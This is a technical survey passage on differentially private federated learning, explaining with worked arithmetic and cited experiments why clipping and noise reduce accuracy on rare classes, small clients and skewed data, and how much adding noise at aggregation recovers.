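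The server averages the clipped differences instead of taking their median because a median requires more noise. In an example from *DP-BREM*, changing one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 by 1 changes the average by 0.2 but can change the median by 1. With 500 numbers, the average would change by only 0.002, while the median could still change by 1. Moving the noise to the server therefore doesn't make every robust rule suitable for private training.

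The server adds noise to the combined momentum, so picking a random subset of clients at each step reduces the privacy loss. Sampling would lose this benefit if clients added the noise before computing their momentum, because each noisy gradient would affect many later steps, and a client left out of one step could reveal the same gradient in another.

The paper reports better accuracy at the same privacy level, and more resistance to untargeted attacks, than several earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten characters. The method is not designed to stop backdoors. In a variant called DP-BREM+, clients generate the noise jointly through a cryptographic protocol that prevents malicious clients from tampering with it, so the variant does not need a trusted server or rely on every client to add noise honestly.

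Momentum averages out chance variation but not lasting differences between honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients sends a consistently different momentum, and the server clips it as it would an attacker's.

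## Why does differential privacy cost more accuracy when data are imbalanced?

Patterns shared by many clients survive clipping and noise because those clients' updates add up. Patterns found in only a few clients or examples stand out much less from the noise, and clipping often removes more of them. Class imbalance, quantity imbalance and label skew each cause this loss in a different way.

### A rare class has few clients behind it

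Suppose a round has K = 100 clients and a noise multiplier of z = 1. Updates from 90 clients push the model towards recognising a common class, and updates from 3 push it towards recognising a rare one. As with attackers, the ratio of a group's push to the noise is at most the number of clients in the group divided by z. The push towards the common class can therefore be up to 90 times the noise, and the push towards the rare class up to 3 times.

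Real pushes are smaller, because part of each update has nothing to do with the class. If a tenth of each update's length points in the useful direction, the ratios fall to 9 for the common class and 0.3 for the rare one. A round then almost always moves the model the right way for the common class, but only 62 per cent of the time for the rare class. The model can still learn the rare class over many rounds, since steady pushes add up faster than noise. But the rare class would need 900 rounds to reach the ratio that the common class reaches in one, and every round adds to the privacy loss.

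Selecting clients at random adds to the difficulty. If 3 per cent of a large population of clients hold the rare class, about one round in 20 will include none of them.

A server that raises z to hide three attackers hides these three honest clients equally well.

### Clipping removes more from poorly learned examples

Under record-level privacy, clipping shortens the gradients of individual examples, and the longest gradients lose the most. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) studied this effect in non-federated training in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*. For a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is the model's error on that example multiplied by the input, so gradients are long for examples that the model gets badly wrong and for examples with unusually large input values.

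A batch might contain 97 examples of a common class and 3 of a rare one, all with inputs of length 1. The model already gives the correct class a probability of 95 per cent for each common example, but only 40 per cent for each rare one. With two classes, the gradient has length 0.07 for each common example and 0.85 for each rare one.

| | Common class | Rare class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch | 97 | 3 | 32 to 1 |
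| Total push without clipping | 6.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Total push with S = 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 23 to 1 |

Without clipping, the rare examples' longer gradients largely make up for their small number. Clipping leaves the common examples' gradients unchanged but shortens each rare example's gradient by 88 per cent, so most of this compensation is lost. The effect should be strongest late in training, once the model has learned the common class and that class's gradients have shrunk. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, another study of training on a single computer, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) likewise note that under-represented groups often have larger gradients.

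Client-level privacy changes the effect of clipping, because the server clips each client's whole update rather than the gradient of each example. If four hospitals each hold 90 healthy scans and 10 that show a disease, their updates will be similar, and clipping will shorten the contributions of both classes by the same proportion. Noise is then the main cause of lost accuracy on the rare class. Clipping again reduces accuracy on that class when only some of the hospitals have scans that show the disease.

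### Small clients send noisier updates

When each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, the noise on the average gradient of a batch of b examples has a standard deviation of zS/b. At a sampling rate of 10 per cent, a client with 100 records averages over about 10 records per step, and a client with 10,000 records averages over about 1,000. Both take ten steps per pass through their data and need the same z for the same ε, so the small client's update has 100 times as much noise.

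If both clients use the same fixed batch size instead, their updates are equally noisy. *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao, 2024) analysed how the noise in an update depends on the batch size and the amount of data. The noise multiplier a client needs is roughly proportional to its sampling rate times the square root of its number of steps. With batches of 10, the large client samples only 0.1 per cent of its records per step, so it can use a tenth of the small client's noise multiplier. But it also takes 100 times as many steps per pass, and each step adds fresh noise, which cancels the benefit of the smaller multiplier.

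In the table, noise and progress are relative to the lowest value in their columns. Progress is how far the update can move the model if every step has the same length and direction.

| Client | Batch size | Steps per pass | z | Noise in the update | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 records, 10% sampling | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 records, fixed batch size | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

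A fixed batch size therefore equalises the noise across clients, but the large client still makes up to 100 times more progress relative to that noise. Its actual advantage would be smaller, because later training steps usually improve the model less than earlier ones. The rule for z is also approximate and holds only when ε is below a threshold, which in this example is 100 times lower for the large client.

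Clients with equal amounts of data can also have different amounts of noise in their updates, for example if a weak device can process only small batches. For a given z, the variance of this noise falls with the cube of the batch size, so a client that uses batches of 16 would have 512 times the variance of one that uses batches of 128. Under the rule above, smaller batches also allow a smaller z, which reduces the ratio to about 64.

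The server's weights determine how much of this noise reaches the model. With 10 per cent sampling and weights proportional to the amount of data, the small client in the table contributes as much noise to the average as the large one, since it has 1 per cent of the large client's weight and 100 times its noise. Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that the average contains the least noise when each client's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise. This would reduce the small client's weight to 0.01 per cent of the large client's, so the model would learn almost nothing from the small client, which matters if its data are unusual.

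### Weighting clients by their data requires more noise

Under client-level privacy with noise added at aggregation, the amount of noise depends on the clients' weights, because it has to hide the largest change that any one client can make to the aggregate. A small client doesn't add extra noise.

Suppose that 99 clients hold 100 records each and one holds 10,000. With equal weights, any client can change the average by at most S/100. With weights proportional to the data, the large client has about half the total weight and can change the average by about S/2, so the noise must be about 50 times as large to give the same ε. Each small client's weight also falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so its contribution relative to the noise is a hundredth of what it was with equal weights.

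In general, weighting clients by dataset size multiplies a client's ratio of push to noise by the size of its dataset divided by the size of the largest. McMahan and colleagues' cap on the weights limits this loss. If weights stopped growing at 1,000 records, the small clients' ratio would be a tenth of what it is with equal weights. Equal weights avoid the loss, but each record at the large client then counts for only a hundredth as much as a record at a small one. That can lower accuracy too if large clients' data are more typical of the people who will use the model.

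### Clients with different classes pull apart

In the earlier example of label skew, three hospitals have only healthy scans and the fourth has all 40 scans that show the disease. Suppose the model classifies almost every scan as healthy. The first three hospitals have little to correct, so each sends an update of length 0.5 that pushes the model slightly further towards "healthy". The fourth sends an update of length 4 in the opposite direction. Before the server divides by the number of hospitals, the updates add up to 2.5 towards recognising the disease. With S = 1, clipping shortens only the fourth update, to length 1. This alone reverses the direction of training, because the total is now 0.5 towards "healthy".

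Taking several local steps can increase the differences in length between clients' updates. If a client takes 32 steps of length 0.1 and its examples pull in different directions, the steps partly cancel, and the update might have a length of about 0.6. If the client has only one or two classes, the steps may all point the same way, giving a length of up to 3.2. A clipping bound of 1 would leave the first update intact and shorten one of length 3.2 by more than two thirds.

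*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) analysed this effect for client-level privacy. In one example, three clients train a model with a single parameter. The best value for the three together is 0, but the best values for their individual datasets are 4, 0.5 and −0.17. The table shows where training settles.

| | One local step | Clients train until they reach their own best value |
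|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0 | 1.44 |
| Clipping with S = 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Label skew doesn't always make clipping harmful. When clients take one local step, clipping moves the result away from the best value. But if they train locally for long, ordinary averaging already misses that value, and clipping brings the result closer to it by limiting the client furthest from the others.

For the general case, Zhang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the squared length of the gradient during training, which should approach zero as the model settles. Let α<sub>k</sub> be the share of client k's update that survives clipping, so that α<sub>k</sub> = 1 if the update is shorter than S and S/‖Δ<sub>k</sub>‖ otherwise. Let α̃<sub>k</sub> be the share that would survive if the client's update contained no randomness from its choice of batches, and ᾱ the average of α̃<sub>k</sub> over all clients.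 The main terms of the limit are

$$\text{ordinary terms} + \frac{2\,\eta_g L\, d\,\sigma^2}{\eta_l\, K Q} + 4G^2 \times \text{average of } \left(|\alpha_k - \tilde{\alpha}_k| + |\tilde{\alpha}_k - \bar{\alpha}|\right)$$

The ordinary terms would be there without clipping or noise. The middle term comes from the noise. In it, d is the number of parameters, Q is the number of local steps, σ is the standard deviation of the noise each client contributes, and η<sub>g</sub> and η<sub>l</sub> are the step sizes of the server and the clients. L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and G is the maximum length of a gradient. The last term comes from clipping and is averaged over clients and rounds. A further clipping term contains the squares of the same differences.

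The difference between α<sub>k</sub> and α̃<sub>k</sub> disappears if clients use all their data at every step. The difference between α̃<sub>k</sub> and ᾱ remains because clients' updates have different lengths. For example, if S = 1 and two clients send updates of length 1 and 4, clipping keeps fractions of 1 and 0.25, and each differs from their average by 0.375. If both updates have length 4, both fractions are 0.25 and the difference is zero. Clipping then shortens the average update without changing its direction, and the server can compensate with a larger step. A low clipping bound therefore causes this bias only when it shrinks clients' updates by different proportions.

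Once σ is set to achieve a given ε, the noise term in the formula is proportional to S²/N², where N is the total number of clients. Having ten times as many clients reduces the noise term to a hundredth of its size but leaves the clipping term unchanged. Clipping bias may therefore be the more persistent problem in a network of millions of phones, while noise may be the greater problem in a group of ten hospitals. This is only a guide, because the formula gives an upper limit on the error.

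Zhang and colleagues measured clipping bias by setting the clipping threshold S to half the average update length and adding no noise. In their skewed version of the EMNIST digits, each client had 230 images of each of two digits and about 5 of each of the others. Clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, by 0.2 per cent with evenly mixed digits and by 3.6 per cent with skewed ones. For ResNet-18, a deeper network, the losses were 0.02 and 0.1 per cent. ResNet-18's updates varied less in length between clients, which fits the formula.

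The paper also reports larger losses from clipping on "non-IID" CIFAR-10 photographs, 7.3 per cent instead of 4.8 for AlexNet. But it describes those clients as having an even mixture of classes and only 50 images each instead of 500, so the result seems to concern small clients rather than label skew.

### Does clipping or noise do more damage?

Tran and colleagues separated the two effects for groups of examples in training on a single computer. They measured a group's excess error, meaning how much higher its error is under private training than under ordinary training. For one training step, the main parts of the excess error for group a are

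$$\underbrace{\eta\; g_a \cdot (g - \bar{g})}_{\text{clipping}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\frac{zS}{b}\right)^2 \mathrm{Tr}(H_a)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here η is the step size, g the average gradient of all examples, ḡ the same average after clipping, and g<sub>a</sub> the average gradient of the group. The clipping part is large when clipping removes the part of the gradient that would have reduced the group's error, so that g − ḡ points the same way as g<sub>a</sub>. Tr(H<sub>a</sub>) measures curvature, or how sharply the group's error bends upwards when the parameters change. Noise is as likely to lower the error as to raise it where the error changes linearly, but at a minimum a movement in either direction raises it.

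The published formula leaves out the batch size, b, although the training algorithm divides the noise by it. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups, but it would overstate the noise part relative to the clipping part, by a factor of about 1,000 for the batches of 32 in the experiments.

The earlier linear classifier shows which examples each effect harms. The values are for two classes and an input of length 1.

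| Probability given to the correct class | Length of the gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 0.1 |

Clipping shrinks gradients most for examples that the model confidently misclassifies, and noise does the most harm to examples that the model classifies with little confidence. A rare class is likely to have a larger share of both kinds of example than a common class.

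According to Tran and colleagues, the clipping part dominates when the clipping bound is low, and the noise part dominates when it is high. They also removed examples from one group or the other in three datasets, covering incomes, bank customers and abalone (a shellfish), and found that a group's relative size had little effect on its excess error. However, the groups differed in race, age or sex, not in the class the model had to predict. A model can learn much of what it needs about a small group from the larger one, which it can't do for a rare class.

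Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for one group than another even when the data are balanced. Esipova and colleagues found such a gap between men and women in census data with equal numbers of each. They also cite counterexamples from Xu and colleagues to the early idea that imbalance was the root cause.

Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping does harm mainly by changing the direction of the average gradient, whereas Tran and colleagues emphasise the length of a group's gradients. Suppose that nine examples have gradients of length 1 pointing east and a tenth has a gradient of length 9 pointing north. Their average points north-east. With S = 1, the clipped average is about 30 per cent shorter and points only 6 degrees north of east. A larger step size can make up for the lost length, but it can't correct the direction.

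One experiment compared the two errors by training models without noise on handwritten digits, with only about 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. One model used the average gradient's original direction and its length after clipping. The other used the original length and the direction after clipping.

| Error from clipping | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
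| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The wrong direction did more harm to both digits, and much more to the rare one. Tran and colleagues had proved a condition under which clipping must hurt one group more than another. Esipova and colleagues tested it on census data, where it failed to predict an actual difference because the proof uses the lengths of gradients but not their directions. Esipova and colleagues' own condition, which includes the directions, came close to the measured difference.

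Their argument that noise adds no bias, and so tends to cancel out over training, is less convincing. It is true of the average movement of the parameters, but the curvature of the loss turns even unbiased movements into a higher expected error. Smaller steps don't remove this extra error at a fixed ε. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would halve the total effect of the noise, but twice as many steps require noise with about twice the variance, which cancels the gain. The experiment with the 8s had no noise, so it can't show whether noise reduces accuracy.

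Better evidence comes from their test of a method that shrinks all gradients by nearly the same factor and so mostly preserves their direction. At the same ε, it raised accuracy on the rare 8s from 26 to 66 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without privacy. Clipping therefore probably caused most of the loss in that experiment. This is consistent with the view that the clipping bound determines whether clipping or noise reduces accuracy more, because a higher bound would have meant less clipping and more noise.

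Both of these analyses concern training on a single computer, so they apply directly to a client that runs DP-SGD on its own data. Client-level training is the same procedure with clients in place of examples, but only if each client takes a single step. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell in federated training with clipping alone, and how much further it fell with added noise. They used 1,920 clients, with 80 in each round and 32 local steps. The digits had label skew, and the photographs were evenly mixed. All the runs with noise had a client-level ε of 1.5, except those with ResNet-18 on the digits, where ε was 5.

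| Network | Digits: clipping | Digits: noise | Photographs: clipping | Photographs: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 1.8% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.5% | 0.2% | 4.8% | −0.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 1.6% | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | −0.2% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Clipping reduced accuracy more than noise did in the simpler networks, but noise reduced it more in the deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks produce updates of more similar length, which reduces clipping bias, but are more sensitive to random changes to their parameters. The choice of network can therefore change whether clipping or noise does more harm, even when the clients and their data stay the same. These losses are averages over all classes, so the rare classes could have lost more accuracy, and for a different reason.

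## How large is the measured loss under imbalance?

In published experiments, private training has lowered accuracy on rare classes by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 50, sometimes while overall accuracy hardly changed. Most of these measurements come from training on a single computer. Few separate the effect of imbalance from other possible causes, such as small datasets, strict privacy or badly chosen training settings, so the loss in one experiment doesn't reliably predict the loss in another.

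### Rare digits, faces and species

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that private training reduces accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. In their main test, they kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the handwritten digit 8 and about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. They compared the 8s with the 2s because the model seldom confuses the two.

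| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 99% | 97% |
| Clipping alone | – | 93% |
| Noise alone | – | 93% |
| Clipping and noise, ε = 6.23 | 98% | 77% |

The non-private model classified the 8s almost as accurately as the 2s, so 500 images were enough to learn from, and an ε of 6.23 is not a strict privacy guarantee. Imbalance is therefore the most likely cause of the 20-point loss. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the loss came from combining them. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between the digits but raised ε, and longer training didn't help.

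This loss would barely change overall accuracy. About a tenth of the standard test images are 8s, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. If the test set were as imbalanced as the training data, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. Esipova and colleagues also trained with about 500 images of the digit 8, and accuracy on 8s fell from 84 per cent without differential privacy to 26 per cent with it. Their non-private model was 13 points less accurate on 8s than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, so differences in the network or its training probably account for part of the larger drop.

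Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in three more realistic tasks, but each has a complication.

- A model that classified faces as male or female lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces. The 500 darker faces came from a different photo collection than the 29,500 lighter ones, and the test set contained only about 83 of them.
- A model that judged the mood of tweets lost more accuracy on African-American English (1,000 tweets) than on standard American English (60,000). Private training on the original tweets was too slow, so the researchers added an emoji to 90 per cent of them that gave away both the mood and the dialect.
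- A model that sorted photographs of wildlife into eight classes nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. Training took about four days, so they completed it with only one group of settings. Reptiles were fairly rare in the data, yet both models recognised them well.

### How small must a group be?

In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect smiles using 30,000 photographs of celebrities, and varied the share of men from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Half of the people in each training set were smiling, so the classes (smiling and not smiling) stayed balanced.

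With 10 per cent men, overall accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent without privacy to 87.5 per cent at ε = 16.2, 85.6 per cent at ε = 4.98 and 71.1 per cent at ε = 1.15. The paper's main claim is that even slight imbalance and loose privacy hurt the smaller group. With 30 per cent men, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 percentage points at both looser privacy settings.

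The detailed results suggest that the men's share had little effect on the difference in accuracy between women and men until it fell to 0.1 per cent of the pictures. A training set of 30,000 then contains 30 men, and with batches of 32, about one batch in 31 includes a man. The loss at that point may come from having so few examples of men. Farrand and colleagues give the disparity there as 19 per cent at ε = 16.2 and 52 per cent at ε = 4.98. If the second figure is in percentage points, the model was right about fewer than half of the men, which is worse than chance if half of them were smiling. The 52 per cent may therefore be a relative increase, or reflect an uneven test set.

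The strictest privacy settings often produced the smallest difference between the groups, because the model had become nearly as bad for women as for men. A narrow gap therefore doesn't show that a private model works well for a small group.

*Neither Private Nor Fair*, by Farrand and colleagues, helped change how researchers saw the role of group size in the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had treated it as a main driver, and the survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) cites Farrand and colleagues, along with Tran and colleagues, as challenging that view.

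### Deaths in intensive care

Health data allow a more direct comparison, because the same patients can supply both balanced and imbalanced tasks. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether a patient would die, stay more than three days or need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in 112,120 chest X-rays.

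The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, however rare the positive cases are. The researchers classify deaths and the X-ray diseases as rare outcomes and the other two tasks as balanced.

| Task and model | No privacy | ε above 100,000 | ε from 0.66 to 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, linear model | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
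| Death, neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Long stay, linear model | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Long stay, neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Vasopressor, linear model | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Vasopressor, neural network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| X-ray diseases, neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The linear models for death and long stays were trained on the same patients with the same ε of 3.54. Private training removed 69 per cent of the death model's advantage over guessing and 47 per cent of the long-stay model's. Neither dataset size nor ε can explain that difference, so it is fairly good evidence that private training harms predictions of rare outcomes more, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. The vasopressor model kept about two thirds of its advantage at a stricter ε of 0.94.

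The X-ray result is much weaker evidence about imbalance. The model did little better than guessing even at an ε of about 174,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so a strict ε wasn't the problem. The training settings may not have suited a large network. A model that fails with almost no privacy can't show whether more data reduces the accuracy loss, although Suriyakumar and colleagues take the result as evidence that it doesn't.

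Private training didn't widen the differences between white and Black patients or between men and women. The researchers think the models had become too inaccurate overall for such differences to appear. They therefore estimated how much each training patient influenced the predictions of death. Private training shifted the most helpful records from those of patients who had died to those of survivors. The estimates varied widely from patient to patient, so the averages are only a rough guide.

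### How much of the loss is poor tuning?

Researchers often choose training settings that work well without privacy and reuse them for private training. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this practice caused much of the unequal loss. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, using six datasets at ε = 5. For each dataset, they tried up to 384 combinations of settings, including step size, batch size and clipping bound, and kept the most accurate combination.

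| Data | Groups compared | Did private training widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | Women and men | Yes | Yes |
| Bar exam results | Women and men | No | Yes |
| Re-arrests | Women and men | Yes | Yes, removing the effect |
| Employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| Photographs of faces | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
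| Handwritten digits | 2s and rare 8s | Yes | No |

Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but fully removed the unequal loss on only one. It didn't narrow the accuracy gap on the digits, the only case in the table with a rare class instead of a small group. This supports Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's original result and fits the earlier argument that a rare class is harder to learn than a small group.

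The employment data had very uneven groups, yet the gap between them widened only in AUC, not in accuracy. In the income data it widened only in accuracy, so a study that reports just one of these measures can miss a loss.

Among the private models, the more accurate ones generally had smaller gaps. Farrand and colleagues' models with the strictest privacy are an exception, because they had lost so much accuracy that little gap remained. Choosing settings by overall accuracy is therefore a sensible start, but trying hundreds of combinations on private data leaks further information that the stated ε of 5 doesn't include.

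Some studies avoid this leak by not tuning. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, ran every model with its default settings on standard imbalanced datasets. A neural network that did well without privacy did poorly with DP-SGD, even though the training gave extra weight to the rare class. Settings tuned for private training might have recovered some of the loss.

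### Reddit users with small and large vocabularies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran one federated experiment. They trained a model to predict the next word in comments by 80,000 Reddit users, who had an average of 247 posts each. Each round used 100 users. The server clipped each user's update and added noise to the aggregate.

The private models reached an accuracy of just over 18 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the non-private one, but needed two to three times as many training rounds. Despite the similar averages, the private model was less accurate than the non-private one for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about as accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with very small ones.

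Private training made the model favour very common words. Many users with tiny vocabularies wrote mostly emojis and symbols. The researchers had replaced these with a single placeholder, so the next "word" was easy to guess. According to the paper's introduction, users with bigger vocabularies lost more accuracy, but this is only partly true.

The noise in this experiment was also far too weak for a privacy guarantee. By the paper's formula, the noise multiplier was about 0.01, compared with 1 in McMahan and colleagues' private language model. The experiment therefore shows how weak differential privacy affects different users. With enough noise for a useful guarantee and only 100 users per round, the losses would probably have been larger.

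### A small overall loss, counted out

A federated experiment with ten clients shows most clearly how an average can hide a loss of accuracy. In *Investigation on the Effect of Data Bias in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Wang (2021) used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The clients had equal shares of the data, and each ran DP-SGD on its own records.

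The test set contained 6,927 low-income people and 2,287 high-income people. The next table shows how many of them each model placed in each class, calculated from the accuracies in the thesis.

| True income | No privacy: predicted low | No privacy: predicted high | ε = 1.2: predicted low | ε = 1.2: predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,299 | 628 | 6,479 | 448 |
| High | 916 | 1,371 | 1,138 | 1,149 |

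The private model classified 222 fewer high earners correctly, but 180 more low earners. That was a net loss of 42 correct classifications out of 9,214, so overall accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, but accuracy on high earners fell from 59.9 to 50.2 per cent.

Part of this change is a shift towards predicting low incomes. The model predicted a high income for 1,597 people instead of 1,999, and those predictions were correct slightly more often, 72 per cent of the time instead of 69. An operator might recover some of the missed high earners by lowering the confidence required to predict a high income, but the model would then misclassify more low earners. Accuracy by class doesn't distinguish such a shift from a real loss of ability to separate the classes, so it is worth reporting the AUC as well.

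The thesis gives the same accuracies for weaker and stricter privacy.

| | No privacy | ε = 100 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.2% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 75.9% |
| Low incomes | 90.9% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| High incomes | 59.9% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 37.6% |

Accuracy on high earners fell by 6 points even at ε = 100, where overall accuracy had barely changed. At ε = 0.2, the model was hardly more accurate overall than predicting a low income for everybody, which would score 75.2 per cent. The non-private model already missed 40 per cent of the high earners, so private training worsened an existing weakness. High earners made up a quarter of the data, so the classes were much less imbalanced than in most medical tasks.

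### Uneven clients

Wang repeated the training with five other ways of dividing the records, 60 experiments in all. In the most uneven of the "non-IID" divisions, each client held records from only two of ten groups defined by sex and race. Accuracy on high earners rose from 38 to 55 per cent at ε = 0.2 and from 50 to 53 per cent at ε = 1.2, although a larger loss would be expected. Without differential privacy, it fell by 2 points.

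One possible explanation is that white men and women made up most of the data, so a few clients held most of the records and could send less noisy updates. The split was also by sex and race rather than income, so it wasn't label skew in the usual sense. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily as more of the data became uneven, so any single comparison is hard to trust.

Wang concludes that uneven data worsened results for under-represented groups, but the evidence is weak. The two smallest groups had only 34 and 28 people in the test set, so one person's result could shift a group's accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points. For the group of 28, accuracy was 82 per cent without privacy, 89 per cent at ε = 1.2 and 64 per cent at ε = 100, an order that privacy can't plausibly explain.

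More recent federated results suggest that strict privacy reduces accuracy more when clients' data are uneven. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) describes a method that lets some clients accept weaker privacy than others. Compared with applying the strictest ε to everyone, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 per cent on evenly shuffled data and 5.7 per cent on uneven data. The paper also reports that differential privacy reduces accuracy more in federated than in centralised training, and attributes this to clients' small datasets. These results measure overall accuracy, so the loss on any rare class could be larger or smaller.

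To measure how much uneven client data adds to the accuracy loss from privacy, an experiment needs four models, trained on even and uneven data, each with and without privacy. If privacy lowers accuracy by 3 points on even data and 8 on uneven data, the unevenness accounts for the additional 5 points. *pfl-research* (2024), a framework for simulating private federated learning, includes a photograph benchmark with these four versions. The uneven versions keep the photographs grouped by owner, and the even versions redistribute the same photographs evenly across clients. The private versions add noise at the aggregation level.

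## How much accuracy does adding noise at aggregation recover?

If a server adds noise once to the sum of K clients' updates, the average contains √K times less noise than if every client adds that amount. In a round of 100 clients, this removes nine tenths of the noise. Rare classes can benefit a great deal, but the server still clips the updates from clients that hold them, and there are still few such clients. No published experiment seems to measure the recovered accuracy at different degrees of imbalance, so we have to estimate the benefit from arithmetic and indirect evidence.

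### The gain from adding the noise once

Under client-level privacy, if each of K clients adds noise of standard deviation zS to every parameter of its clipped update, the independent draws partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √K·zS. Dividing by K leaves noise of zS/√K in the average. If the server instead adds a single draw of standard deviation zS to the sum, the average contains noise of only zS/K:

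$$\frac{zS/\sqrt{K}}{zS/K} = \sqrt{K}$$

With K = 100 clients, a clipping norm of S = 1 and a noise multiplier of z = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 if each client adds its own noise and 0.01 if the server adds noise once at aggregation.

In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 clients push the model towards recognising a common class and 3 push it towards a rare one. A tenth of each update's length points in the useful direction. The table gives the ratio of push to noise for each class, followed by the chance that one round moves the model in the right direction.

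| | Push | Client-side noise | Aggregation-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common class, 90 clients | 0.09 | 0.9 (82%) | 9 (almost 100%) |
| Rare class, 3 clients | 0.003 | 0.03 (51%) | 0.3 (62%) |

Adding noise at aggregation instead of at the clients raises the ratio of push to noise tenfold for both classes, but the model could learn the common class either way. With client-side noise, a single round is only slightly more likely to move the model towards the rare class than away from it. The rare class's total push reaches three times the noise after 100 rounds with aggregation-level noise and after 10,000 rounds with client-side noise. In general, client-side noise requires K times as many rounds to reach the same ratio.

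### What the extra noise pays for

The two procedures in this example have the same noise multiplier but protect against different observers. Client-side noise hides each update even from the server. The survey *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) notes that a local guarantee implies the weaker central guarantee. Someone who sees only the average also learns much less with client-side noise, because the sum contains ten times as much noise as a trusted server would add.

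At equal ε, the gap can be wider than √K. Choosing clients at random lowers ε only against an observer who doesn't know which clients took part, as Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) point out in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. The server usually knows because it contacts the clients, so protecting them from the server at the same ε requires a larger z.

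Comparing record-level noise added by clients with client-level noise added at aggregation is unfair even at equal ε, because the difference in accuracy reflects both where the noise is added and whether it protects records or clients. If both methods protect records and the clients use the same batch size and clipping bound, the factor of √K applies again.

### More clients in each round

The gain is about 3 for ten hospitals, 32 for 1,000 phones and 100 for 10,000 phones. The next table gives the ratio of the rare class's push to the noise in the same example, with 3 per cent of clients holding that class.

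| Clients per round | Clients with the rare class | Client-side noise | Aggregation-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 30 |

With 10,000 clients, client-side noise only gives the rare class the ratio that aggregation-level noise gives it with 100.

McMahan and colleagues needed large rounds to reduce the noise enough for their private language model to learn from Reddit posts. With 100 users per round, S = 20 and z = 1, the noise on each parameter of the average would have been 0.2, a level that destroyed the model's accuracy. All the private models in the table had z = 1, and ε is calculated for 5,000 rounds and 763,430 users.

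| Users per round | Noise in the average | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

If each of the 5,000 users had added their own noise, the average would have contained noise of 0.21, about the level that destroyed accuracy. This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that where the noise is added can determine whether a model learns at all.

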